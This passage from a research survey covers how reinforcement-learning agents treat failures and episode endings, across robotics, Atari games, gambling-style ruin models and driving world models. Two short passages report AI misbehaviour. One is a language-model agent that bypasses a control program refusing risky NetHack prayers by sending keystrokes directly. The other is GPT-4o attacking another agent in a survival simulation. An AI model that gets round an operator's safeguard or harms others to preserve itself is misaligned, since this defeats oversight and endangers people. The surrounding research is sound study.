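1. The gap between its estimates for the states before and after the failure.
2. The gap between its estimate for the state before the failure and the value of receiving the last reward forever.

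At a discount factor of 0.99 and Kobayashi's usual setting, the deduction is about an eighth of the two gaps combined. If the estimate is −60 before the failure and −80 after it, and the last reward is −1.5, then receiving that reward forever is worth −150. The gaps from −60 to −80 and from −60 to −150 are 20 and 90, so the deduction is about 14. The target becomes −1.5 + 0.99 × (−80) − 14, or about −94. If the learner had valued the ending at zero, the target would have been −1.5, and failing would have looked much better than carrying on.

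The gaps and the deduction both shrink when an episode stops in a steady state, such as when a well-trained runner reaches a time limit. The learner therefore doesn't treat every stop as a serious failure.

The table shows average scores on the double pendulum over 12 training runs. One algorithm was based on PPO and the other on SAC, both standard methods.

| Value given to the ending | PPO-based, positive rewards | PPO-based, negative rewards | SAC-based, positive rewards | SAC-based, negative rewards |
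|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| As if the episode had continued | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Deliberately too low | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

The deliberate underestimate was the only method that worked in all four columns, although scores varied a lot between runs. It was also the only one that taught the real robot to swing without overloading its motors. Results were mixed on four other simulated tasks. With the SAC-based algorithm, valuing the last state as if the episode had continued scored highest on all four. Kobayashi thinks the underestimate sometimes made agents explore too much.

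Valuing the last state in this way amounts to truncating the episode. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* recommends this for emergency stops, partly because its proofs assume that a stop doesn't change how the environment works. Truncation removes the incentives both to avoid the stop and to cause it. But the agent then needs some other signal that it has done something wrong, as Kobayashi's overloaded motors showed.

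### Keeping every reward above zero

Designers of walking robots usually deal with the problem by rewarding the robot for staying upright. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for learning to walk from human movement, the reward includes a constant bonus at every time step. Its stated purpose is to discourage early endings and to keep the total reward positive.

The size of the bonus matters. *Learning to Locomote* trained a simulated two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 per step, then tested all the agents without it. The bonus of 1 gave by far the best results. Agents trained without a bonus had trouble discovering how to walk at all, while those trained with a bonus of 5 concentrated on staying up and neglected the rest of the task.

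Negative rewards cause a further problem for CaT, which multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ when the agent violates a limit. If the agent expects those rewards to total −100, a δ of 0.1 changes the total to −90, so the violation gives the agent a bonus of 10 instead of a penalty.

A positive total doesn't fully solve this, because the multiplier also shrinks any penalties inside the reward, which is the problem Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoided with their lunar robot. If a robot gets 3 for its task and loses 2 for using power, a violation with a δ of 0.5 lowers the total from 1 to 0.5, so the robot is still worse off. If the task reward is only 1, the same violation raises the total from −1 to −0.5, which leaves the robot better off.

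This effect is a particular problem because the quantities designers penalize tend to rise with the ones they limit. A robot that exceeds its torque limit usually also draws more power, so its power penalty shrinks just when its power use is highest. When δ is 1, as it is for the most serious violations, the power penalty disappears and training doesn't favor a small overload over a huge one.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues therefore replace each penalty with a reward for good behaviour. The robot earns exp(−*power* / μ), where μ is half the motors' normal peak power. This reward is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 at half of peak power and 0.14 at full peak power. A violation can now only reduce the total reward. They treat jerky movements the same way, and rescale their measure of stability to run from 0 to 1.

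The argument for this rule is mathematical. The experiments compared the robot with versions that had some or all of the softer limits removed, but not with a version that used ordinary penalties, so they don't show how much the rule helps. Like the survival bonus, the rule also gives a robot steady reward for standing still, which uses little power and involves no jerky movement. The task reward therefore has to be large enough to make moving worthwhile.

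*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) considers multiplying the reward by zero whenever an agent breaks a rule, but rejects the idea because this would raise a negative reward to zero and count two violations no more than one. Instead, the agent estimates rule-breaking and reward separately. It first selects the actions expected to break the rules least, then picks the one among them with the highest expected reward. Whether the reward is positive or negative no longer affects whether the agent breaks a rule, but the agent will give up any amount of reward to avoid even a slightly higher risk of breaking one.

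### Caution and gambling near ruin

In the toy problem, the agent is in the same situation at every step. In many real tasks, it can be closer to failure or further away, and this can change its attitude to risk even if the rules and rewards stay the same. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) studies this with a model that resembles a gambler's bank balance.

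The state is the agent's balance, a whole number *S*. If *S* falls to 0 or below, the agent is ruined, which ends the episode and has a fixed value of zero or less. The safe action changes *S* by a fixed amount. The risky action raises *S* by one amount with probability *p* and otherwise lowers it by another. The reward is the change in *S*. The agent maximizes expected discounted reward and has no built-in dislike of risk.

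In Chen's main example of growth, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with 65% probability and subtracts 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The discount factor is 0.95 and ruin is worth −100. Far from ruin, the agent always takes the risky action. In the 30 states nearest ruin, where one loss would ruin it, the agent takes the safe action, although this gains 4.1 less per step on average. It climbs slowly until it can survive a loss, then switches to the risky action.

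If ruin were worth zero, like an ordinary ending, instead of −100, the same equations would make gambling the better choice in states such as *S* = 15. Losing future rewards would not alone be enough of a deterrent to justify such a slow climb.

In the example of decline, both actions lower the balance on average. The safe action subtracts 16. The risky action adds 30 with a probability of 40% and subtracts 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The discount factor is again 0.95, but ruin is now worth −100,000. The agent mostly plays safe, but it gambles in the 16 states nearest ruin. Playing safe there guarantees ruin on the next step, while the gamble has a 40% chance of postponing it. Chen calls this the "hail Mary" effect. Ruin will come eventually whatever the agent does, but because of discounting, the penalty counts for less the later it comes.

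Chen's agent is reckless in a different way from Kobayashi's pendulum. The pendulum fell because falling ended its losses, while Chen's agent gambles to avoid ruin because it has no safe way to do so. If ruin in this example were worth zero, the agent would stop gambling in those 16 states. It would take the safe action and be ruined immediately, because this ends the decline with a loss of 16, while gambling loses at least 18 on average.

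Chen compares these patterns with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People tend to avoid gambles when they stand to gain and to accept them when they stand to lose. They also weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Chen's agent shows the same switch between caution and gambling. To compare the weight of losses, Chen divides the fall in the agent's value after a loss by the rise after a win. Far from ruin in a growing environment, this ratio settles at

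λ̄ = (*z*^(−*r*) − 1) / (1 − *z*),

where *r* is the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, and *z* is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

β(*pz* + (1 − *p*)*z*^(−*r*)) = 1.

Suppose wins and losses are the same size (*r* = 1), *p* = 0.65, and the discount factor β is 0.95. The second equation becomes 0.6175*z*² − *z* + 0.3325 = 0, which gives *z* ≈ 0.467. With *r* = 1, the first formula simplifies to 1/*z*, so the ratio is about 2.14. A loss therefore lowers the agent's value about twice as much as an equal win raises it, purely because losses bring the agent closer to ruin. In the main growth example, where a loss is 1.25 times the size of a win, the ratio is 2.23.

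The ratio resembles the human figure partly because of the numbers chosen. When wins and losses are the same size, the ratio is 1.55 if the chance of winning is 55% and 4.34 if it is 80%. A ratio above 1 doesn't make the agent cautious, since the agent in the growth example still gambles at every step once it is far from ruin.

Chen solved the model for 495 combinations of settings. Near ruin, the agent played safe in growing environments and gambled in all 69 declining ones. The formula matched the 343 solutions for growth with a typical error of 0.14%. Adding random variation to the size of each step, up to half the size of a loss, changed the ratio by less than 10%.

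These solutions assume that the agent knows the odds. Chen also trained an agent by Q-learning, a basic form of trial-and-error learning, for 500,000 episodes in each of the two main examples. Its learned values correlated with the exact ones at 0.98 in the growth example and 1.00 in the decline example, and it showed the same pattern of caution and gambling. This agent started each episode in a random state and chose half its actions at random, so it had much more experience close to ruin than an agent that quickly learned to stay away would have had. The agent also stored a separate value for every state and action, so the test doesn't show that a neural network would learn the same pattern.

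Chen's agent is risk-neutral throughout. It would accept any gamble that raised its expected total reward, however slightly, and its caution comes entirely from where ruin lies and what it would lose there. An agent trained in a growing environment has therefore not acquired a general preference for safety, and the same algorithm trained in a declining one will gamble. The model has only one dimension and two actions, and Chen doesn't claim that it explains human choices. A later section covers whether more complex agents, such as language models, carry a learned attitude to risk into new settings.

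## Does an agent need to experience what follows a failure? Evidence from games

Many Atari games give the player several lives. The player loses a life by dropping the ball in Breakout or hitting a shark in Seaquest, and the game goes on until none are left. Researchers have trained agents on the same games in two ways, ending the training episode either at each lost life or only when the game is over.

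Under the first rule, the game usually continues after the agent loses a life, so the agent sees what follows the failure. But the learner counts future reward after the loss as zero and treats the next life as a separate episode, so it never connects the failure with what came after. Under the second rule, it can make that connection.

Most of the direct comparisons date from 2016 to 2018. Newer agents score far higher, but many still use the same kind of value update.

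### Why DQN's designers ended episodes at a lost life

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced the life-loss rule in 2015 with DQN, the first program to reach human-level scores on a large share of Atari games. They used the rule only in training, and test episodes lasted the whole game. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex rebuilt DQN and found that the original paper hardly discussed the rule, although it was "essential for achieving their performance".

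DQN was trained on two games under both rules. In Breakout, the agent whose episodes ended at each lost life improved much faster. The other agent reached similar scores about halfway through training, but its results varied more. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and more moving objects, ending episodes at each lost life gave clearly better results throughout training.

Ending the episode when an agent loses a life can greatly increase the penalty for losing one. Suppose an agent has three lives, each lasts 300 steps, and every step earns a reward of 1. If a lost life ends the episode, losing the first life at the start takes away the discounted reward from the next 300 steps. If only the end of the game counts, the same loss brings that end forward from 900 steps away to 600, so the agent loses the rewards from steps 601 to 900, which are discounted more heavily.

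| Discount factor | Cost of losing the first life if it ends the episode | Cost if only game over ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95 | 0.2 |
| 0.997 | 198 | 33 |
| 0.999 | 259 | 142 |

Most Atari agents of the time used a discount factor of 0.99. At that setting, losing the first life under the game-over rule barely lowers the agent's discounted return, and a noisy learner could easily miss a difference of 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent can learn from the game-over rule that losing a life matters.

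### The bricks left over in Breakout

In Breakout, each new life starts with the bricks left over from the previous life, so few remain if the agent has played well. When each life counts as a separate episode, the starting state therefore depends on how the agent played before, whereas the standard theory assumes that starting states come from a fixed distribution. Roderick and colleagues list this as a theoretical flaw in the life-loss rule.

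The life-loss rule also means that the learner gives a life no credit for progress that helps the next one. A good strategy in Breakout is to break through the bricks at one side, so that the ball bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. If the agent opens such a gap and then misses the ball, the gap is still there in the next life, but the learner credits the first life only with the points scored before the miss.

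This probably does little harm in Breakout, where keeping the ball in play is the right policy under either rule, just as staying upright was for the walking robots.

### When losing a life is useful

In some games the best policy loses a life, though Roderick and colleagues found such a game hard to imagine. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues' agent died on purpose to repeat an easy level. Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked doors, traps and rare rewards, is another example.

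*First return, then explore* (2020) describes an agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge with no penalty for losing a life. It learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. This caused trouble only because the agent often reached the final room on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software stops a player from advancing to the next level. The researchers then ended its episodes at the first death.

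The toy problem shows the same behaviour. Say the risky action has a hazard of 10%, and a failure now loses the agent one life, after which play resumes immediately. On its last life, the agent plays safe, and its position is worth 100. With a life to spare, a failure still leaves it in a position worth 100, so the extra half point makes the risky action better at any hazard, even if failure is certain. The agent's position is worth about 105 with two lives and 109 with three. An agent whose episodes end at each lost life plays safe from the start and gets only 100.

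The game is the same under both rules, so the designer has to decide what a lost life represents. If lives are just a resource for scoring points, the life-loss rule makes this agent too careful, but if a lost life stands for something the designer wants to avoid, such as a damaged robot, the game-over rule makes it too careless.

### Comparing the rules game by game

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, found that the life-loss rule greatly lowered their agent's score in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens and played a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. After 200 million frames, it averaged 142.5 points under the life-loss rule and 1,127 under the game-over rule. They argue that in most games, losing a life is very different from starting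 a new episode.

They call this evidence anecdotal, and the figures warrant some caution. In the version without random repeats, the two rules have the same reported average, 273.7, which may be a misprint. Their main results also list 142.5 for a setting that the text describes as having no life-loss signal.

| Game | Episode ends at each lost life | Episode ends at game over |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Roderick and colleagues) | Fast early progress | Similar scores from about halfway, but more variable |
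| Seaquest (Roderick and colleagues) | Higher scores throughout | Lower scores throughout |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Bellemare and colleagues) | Average 142.5, best 500 | Average 1,127, best 3,600 |

Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) used *Dopamine*, a software package for this kind of research, to compare the rules again, with five training runs per setting. They tested DQN and two of its successors, C51 and Rainbow. The life-loss rule improved scores in some of the simpler games. They cite Bellemare and colleagues' results for the harm it does in others, and explain that the rule keeps the agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life.

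They also found that the choice could greatly change reported scores, but affected DQN less than its successors. This doesn't fit easily with Roderick and colleagues' view that the rule was essential to DQN. Both teams tested few games, and other differences between their programs could explain the disagreement.

### Caution against general ability

Two research teams objected to the life-loss rule for different reasons. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) says the rule "naturally makes the agent risk averse", because an action that ends the episode has a value of zero. The team inferred this from the update rule and did not measure it. They ended their own training episodes only at game over or after 50,000 steps, to match demonstrations in which a human expert kept playing after losing a life.

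*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends using only the game-over signal. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on Atari games, is meant to test whether one program can learn many games without special help, such as being told when it has lost a life. Machado and colleagues also doubt that this information is useful overall, but they concede that an agent trained only on game overs often has difficulty learning that losing a life matters.

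Both objections could be true. The life-loss rule could make an agent more cautious and still lower its score, as in the toy problem with spare lives. Atari researchers usually report scores, which don't measure how much risk an agent took. To measure that, they would have to count lost lives or test how often the agent takes a dangerous shortcut at different odds of failure.

Later agents have not needed the life-loss rule, despite the claim that it is essential. Pohlen and colleagues trained an agent without the rule, using a discount factor of 0.999, and it beat the average human on 40 of 42 games. They also used human demonstrations and several other improvements, so the result can't be attributed to the discount factor alone.

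Ending episodes at each lost life doesn't change every research finding either. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that agents in a group often learn worse from shared data than a single agent does from its own. They followed Machado and colleagues' recommendation, then repeated part of the study with episodes that ended at each lost life and found the same effect.

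### Marking the lost life and playing on

*Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) provides the most recent test. Its agent, BTR, learns from a memory of past steps. In one version, the memory records each lost life as the end of an episode, but the game continues. The agent therefore gets a signal to avoid losing lives and still sees later parts of the game.

Clark and colleagues distinguish this from ending the episode at a lost life, which would send the agent back to the start. But according to Roderick and colleagues, the next life in DQN's training also continued from the same board. So the 2025 test is closer to the 2015 rule than you would expect from its separate name.

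Clark and colleagues compared versions with and without this life information on three games, using three training runs for the version that had it. They concluded that the two versions' scores are not comparable. They left the information out for their main results.

Without a special signal for lost lives, BTR averaged 7.4 across 60 games, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. It matched or beat humans on 52 games, so a modern agent can learn most Atari games well without the signal. BTR's discount factor of 0.997 may help, since it raises the value lost with the first life in the calculation above from 0.2 to 33, but Clark and colleagues didn't test its effect separately.

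### Agents for which death is one more transition

A designer can go further and remove every ending, including game over. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) did this in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents were rewarded only for surprise, measured as the error in their predictions of what would happen next.

The researchers removed the endings because an ending reveals information about the task. In Breakout, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is 1 for each step it stays alive, much as Kostrikov and colleagues' hopper learned to stay up from a constant reward. Without an ending, the learner values the state after a death like any other, so death becomes "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

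In practice, dying shows the agent little that is new, because it sends the agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the agent plays, and running out of lives restores the familiar full wall. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play to see new patterns, and it scores points as it does so.

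Dying then sets the agent back by the time it takes to reach something new again. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 per step in unfamiliar territory and 0.1 per step at the start, and needs 50 steps to get back. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death lowers its total discounted reward by about 35. If the death ended the episode, it would lower that total by 99.

The better of the two main versions earned more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Beating a random player is a weak test, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent could do worse than random. The method teaches caution only if the start of the game is dull, because the agent would have a reason to die if dying led somewhere new.

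A second study by some of the same researchers, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), argues that ending the reward for curiosity at game over makes an agent too cautious. Its example is Alice, who is trying a difficult manoeuvre to reach a secret room in a video game. If she fails, she has to replay the familiar early part, which is tedious, but she can still enjoy the game afterwards. An agent that counts everything after game over as zero overestimates how much she would lose by failing.

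In Montezuma's Revenge, agents rewarded only for novelty explored more rooms when that reward continued after game over, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24. Points need different treatment because an agent that could keep collecting them across games might find an easy reward near the start, end the game deliberately and repeat the cycle forever.

Burda and colleagues therefore estimate two values and add them together. One counts future points only until game over, and the other counts future novelty even after it. If future points are worth 40 and future novelty is worth 60, and novelty would still be worth 50 after a game over, then a game over lowers the total by 50. It would lower the total by 100 if both values stopped at game over. Agents found more rooms with this combination than when both values stopped, but their average scores were similar.

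Once the agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they also kept putting themselves in danger, a habit that a safety designer would dislike. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay interesting because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

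### Games with permanent death

In NetHack and Slay the Spire, a dead character can't come back, so ending the training episode at death matches the game. But an agent that dies early gets little practice at the later dangers.

In the card game Slay the Spire 2, a winning run at the highest difficulty takes several hundred decisions, and most losses occur in late boss fights that a learner seldom reaches. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, address this by starting many training episodes from situations the agent has already visited, which their software can recreate exactly. They choose more of these situations from the parts of the game where the agent loses full runs.

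The trained agents won 8.05% of 12,800 new games at the highest difficulty and 80.2% at the lowest. Networks from another system, AlphaSpire, won 0.55% at the highest difficulty when they played without searching ahead. The two systems differ in more than their restarts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of practising near failure. But the method shows that death can remain final in training while the agent still gets plenty of experience in the situations that lead to it.

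Studies of language models in these games mostly measure progress. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes DemoEvolve, a system that uses human demonstrations to improve the software around a language model. DemoEvolve raised the average floor reached in Slay the Spire 2 from 18.2 to 28.8. *AgenticSTS* (2026) uses the same game to study memory, in runs that typically last about 80 minutes and involve 67 strategic decisions. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains language models on NetHack and reports the game score and a measure of progress based on dungeon depth and experience level. An agent can do badly on any of these measures because it is reckless or plays poorly.

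A language model may also be cautious without having died in training, because its instructions can describe the danger. The NetHack prompt in *PRO-LONG* (2026) includes the rule that reaching zero hit points ends the run, and advice against trading blows when health is low.

The wording of a prompt can have a large effect on how an agent behaves. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed two agents in a simulation where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o, now an old model, attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials under the standard prompt, but in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Claude Sonnet 4 did not attack under either prompt. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. The experiment also changed the prompt, not the training.

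*Agent Plasticity* (2026) includes a case in which a language-model agent seems to have benefited from an earlier death. In NetHack, prayer can heal a character, but only one that is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. Claude Opus 5.5 played through a control program that refused risky prayers, but the agent could bypass it by sending keystrokes directly. At the first checkpoint, the agent bypassed the program to pray with 3 of 18 hit points left, and its character died with a score of 576. After that, the agent's notes included a rule to pray only through the program. At the tenth checkpoint, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, recovered fully and reached a score of 25,822. The character's death was permanent, but the written rule carried over to later games. Later agents still sometimes bypassed the check and died while praying.

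## Does the agent learn how likely and how bad a catastrophe is?

The toy problem showed that an agent can be cautious without knowing how likely failure is. To judge a risk, it needs to know both how often a failure happens (its frequency) and how much harm it does (its severity). How training handles failures has different effects on what the agent learns about each.

### Frequency and severity

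Suppose a delivery robot makes 1,000 training runs and fails in 50 of them, a rate of 5%. It stumbles in 45 of those runs, and its battery explodes in the other five. The designer would rate the actual harm as 2 for a stumble and 1,000 for an explosion. From the point of failure, the robot could have earned an average of 40 more in reward by finishing the run.

| What happens at a failure | Failure rate in the data | Loss counted for a stumble | Loss counted for an explosion |
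|---|---|---|---|
| The run ends | 5% | 40 | 40 |
| The robot loses 10 and continues | 5% | 10 | 10 |
| The designer drops the run from the data | 0% | none | none |
| Real cost | 5% | 2 | 1,000 |

Ending the run preserves the 5%, so a predictor trained on these runs could learn how often the robot fails. But the robot loses the same 40 in reward whether it stumbles or explodes, which can lead it to choose the wrong route. Suppose a gravel path causes a stumble in 5% of runs, a route past a furnace causes an explosion in 4%, and the routes are otherwise equal. Over 1,000 runs, the robot loses 2,000 on the gravel and 1,600 by the furnace, so it learns to go past the furnace, even though the actual damage is 100 on the gravel and 40,000 by the furnace. The lost reward also depends on when the run ends, so a stumble at the start loses more than an explosion near the end.

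A designer can set a penalty of 2 for a stumble and 1,000 for an explosion, or give each kind of ending its own terminal reward, as long as the environment can detect the difference. Either way, the agent learns the designer's estimate of the harm. It can learn severity for itself only if the episode continues and the harm reduces its own later reward, as when the racing car described earlier lost about 38 steps to each crash. It can't learn the severity of harm to others this way.

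Dropping the failures hides both quantities, even if a pessimistic offline learner still keeps away from danger.

Severe failures also tend to be rare, so even complete data contain little information about them. Five explosions in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If explosions happened once in 2,000 runs on average, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000.

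### Forgetting a danger by avoiding it

Failures that enter the data may later drop out of it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues describe agents that have to keep repeating a mistake to remember it.

This happens because, as with Saunders and colleagues' Pong agents, an agent that is good at avoiding a danger stops collecting examples of it. A DQN agent learns from a memory of recent steps, and new steps replace old ones. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because new steps replace the record of the penalty along with the failure.

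Lipton and colleagues built a simple game to demonstrate this. A player on a hill earns more reward the higher it stands. Each move takes it about a hundredth of the hill's width to the left or right, with some random variation, and it falls off if it passes either edge. The best policy is to climb when below a certain height and step back down when above it. A DQN agent quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it climbed from every position and went over the edge. The researchers attribute this to the shape of the reward, which keeps rising up to the edge.

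Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates how close the agent is to a catastrophe. After each catastrophe, the method stores the last few states before it in a danger memory, which it never empties. It stores the earlier states of the episode in a safe memory. The second network trains on equal numbers of examples from each, and its output, *F*, is a number between 0 and 1. Leaving out the discount factor, the agent's target for a step becomes

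*reward* + *best estimated value of the next state* − λ*F*,

where λ sets the strength of the fear. With λ at 40, the setting for the hill game, an output of 0.25 lowers the target by 10.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, the method worked reliably only with a wider danger zone, covering the 20 steps before a failure. With a narrow zone, the warning sometimes came only five steps before the failure, too late to prevent it. Replaying old catastrophes more often, without the second network, did not help.

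Lipton and colleagues also tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the score in all three and reduced deaths in Asteroids, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. The researchers suggest the agent may have found a way to trade lives for points.

The second network doesn't learn the true probability of catastrophe either, because half its training examples are dangerous whatever the proportion in the game. If 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only about 1%. Old examples also inflate the output, since a state that was deadly early in training may be safe once the agent is more skilled. The output works as a warning, but a designer would have to rescale it before using it as a probability. The designer also still chooses the severity, in this case by setting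 λ.

### Averaging over the steps before a failure

An agent can underestimate failures even when its data contains plenty of them, if the algorithm learns only from the steps before them. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this happens in contrastive reinforcement learning, a method for teaching agents to reach goals without a hand-written reward.

The method takes a step from a recorded run, picks a later state from the same run at random, and treats that state as a goal the agent reached. A network learns to score such pairs of actions and goals above mismatched ones. The method picks nearer states more often. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, it picks the state one step ahead 1% of the time, the state two steps ahead 0.99% of the time, and so on.

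If the run ends in a fall, no later states exist to pick from. The standard algorithm picks only from the states before the fall and treats them as the whole future. This discards what Li, Duan and colleagues call the survival mass, the probability that a random look-ahead lands before the failure. For a run with *L* steps left before the failure, the survival mass is

1 − γ^*L*.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by either of two actions. It falls 10 steps after the hasty one but stays up for 500 steps after the careful one, so the survival masses are 0.096 and 0.993. If the robot is at the goal for half of its discounted time upright in both cases, the true values are about 0.05 and 0.50. The standard algorithm in effect divides each value by its survival mass, so both come out at 0.5.

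The proof relies on dividing by survival mass, which is never above 1, so the division can't lower an estimate. On average, the algorithm therefore never undervalues a goal, and it overvalues goals most when failure comes soonest. The environment ends the episode at the failure, but the learner never counts the lost future as zero, so ending the episode has the same effect as filtering.

Li, Duan and colleagues make two corrections. They weight each training example by the survival mass of its run, so that short runs count for less. They also train a small network to predict the survival mass of each action, and add the logarithm of its prediction to the action's score. In the example, this lowers the hasty action's score by 2.3 and barely changes the careful action's score. To train the small network, they pick a random look-ahead for each example and record whether the run survived that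 long. The only safety information they need is whether the run ended in failure.

The method increased average survival time and time spent at the goal in all 12 simulated tasks, which had episodes of up to 1,000 steps. A four-legged robot's time at its goal rose from 277 steps to 684, and a humanoid's from 22 to 266. In five tasks, though, the agent reached the goal at least once in a smaller share of episodes.

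Most of the improvement comes from predicting survival. In a separate humanoid experiment with smaller networks, the agent trained with the standard method spent 14 steps at the goal. Reweighting the examples alone raised this to 28, predicting survival alone raised it to 289, and doing both raised it to 297.

The predicted survival mass rose along with actual survival during training, which is encouraging but isn't a test of calibration. The method treats any run that reaches the time limit without a failure as if it would also have survived any longer look-ahead, which pushes the predictions up. Survival mass also depends only on when a run ends, so a stumble that ends a run counts the same as a fall into a pit.

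### Futures that never appear in the data

A world model predicts what will happen after an action, so that a planner can compare actions before trying them. Designers often train these models on recorded data with hardly any failures. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) explains that collisions are rare on public roads, and that the drivers who collect the data usually resolve a conflict before it becomes a collision. Dangerous situations in the recordings therefore nearly always end safely, and a model trained on them learns to predict safe outcomes.

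The researchers collected 100 dashcam scenes that ended in a collision involving the camera car. They gave each model a frame from shortly before the crash and the path the car then took, and had it generate a video of what followed. When the frame came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9% and 12% of the scenes. The researchers' own model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, did so in 86%.

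The existing models often generated videos without the crash by changing basic facts of the scene. Most commonly, the camera car left its prescribed path, for instance by stopping. In other videos, the gap to the car in front stopped closing, and in one, a van crossing the road vanished. The accident videos may not fully explain the difference between the models, because the new one also had a different training objective and more training on this kind of footage.

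A model that always predicted a crash would score 100% on that test, so the researchers also ran the models on 50 collision-free clips from the same collection. The new model generated a collision in 8% of them, compared with 2% for each existing model. On 100 clips from a data set of routine driving, no model generated a collision in more than 1%.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 8% is acceptable depends on how often crashes really happen. Suppose one in 1,000 such situations leads to a crash. Out of 100,000 situations, the new model would predict 86 of the 100 crashes and about 8,000 that don't happen, so only about 1% of its predicted crashes would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 8% of its predicted crashes would be real. Roughly 40% of the distinct clips in its training data showed a crash, a far higher share than on any road. That helps the model recognize a crash, but gives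 no reason to expect it to predict crashes at the right overall frequency.

Even so, the model led to better decisions in a braking test. In six trials, a person drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy that crossed its path. The researchers later used the models to choose between braking and driving on at 30 moments before the dummy started to cross and 30 moments after. For each option, the model generated a video, and a formula scored it for safety, progress and comfort.

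| Model | Correctly drove on before the crossing | Correctly braked during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Model trained on accidents too | 90% | 100% |

The new model made three mistakes. Each time, it chose to brake slightly too early, at the last moment before the dummy moved. It takes about 23 seconds to generate one video, so it could not have driven the van itself.

Robot world models have a similar problem, which *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls optimism bias. The paper tested 12 model configurations on actions that should fail, such as gripping an object too weakly or letting go too early. Models across the test often predicted success, and realistic-looking video was a poor guide to whether a model followed the action it received.

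Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tried to correct this by changing the actions in successful recorded demonstrations, carrying out the altered versions to see which failed, and training existing models on the results. In one group of simulated tasks, a model rated 80% of 484 new failures as likely successes before this training, and between 30% and 43% afterwards, depending on the training run. For a real robot arm, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

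The gap between the values the model gave to successes and to failures depended heavily on the kind of failure in the training data. With equal numbers of failures, the average gap was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations but only 0.014 after training on failures from the robot's own new attempts. An altered demonstration shows a different action and outcome from the same starting point, which is direct evidence of what the action changed.

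Xu and colleagues also found a case where low optimism was misleading. On a group of longer tasks, their model rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. It gave almost everything a low value, so its ratings were useless for identifying failures.

These results count against the assumption behind PROCO, the method that simulates crashes using a model trained only on safe data. But safe data don't always produce an optimistic model. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a robot world model that generated realistic failures, such as stopping short of an object, after fine-tuning only on successful demonstrations. These individual examples don't show how often the model predicts the right outcome. PROCO's prediction task is also easier than a video model's, since it only involves predicting how the robot moves.

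### Overestimating a risk after a bad result

An agent can also overestimate a risk if it stops taking an action after a bad result. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids all stoves, including cold ones.

The effect arises because learners correct overestimates more readily than underestimates. An agent that overestimates an option's value keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while an agent that underestimates it chooses it less and gets little evidence to the contrary.

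Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives an example in which payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average is positive and one more otherwise. Ten new results shrink a first average of +1 to about +0.17, while one new result shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67. Across many learners, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. This bias occurs whenever the learner samples less after a bad start, and it is larger when payoffs are more variable.

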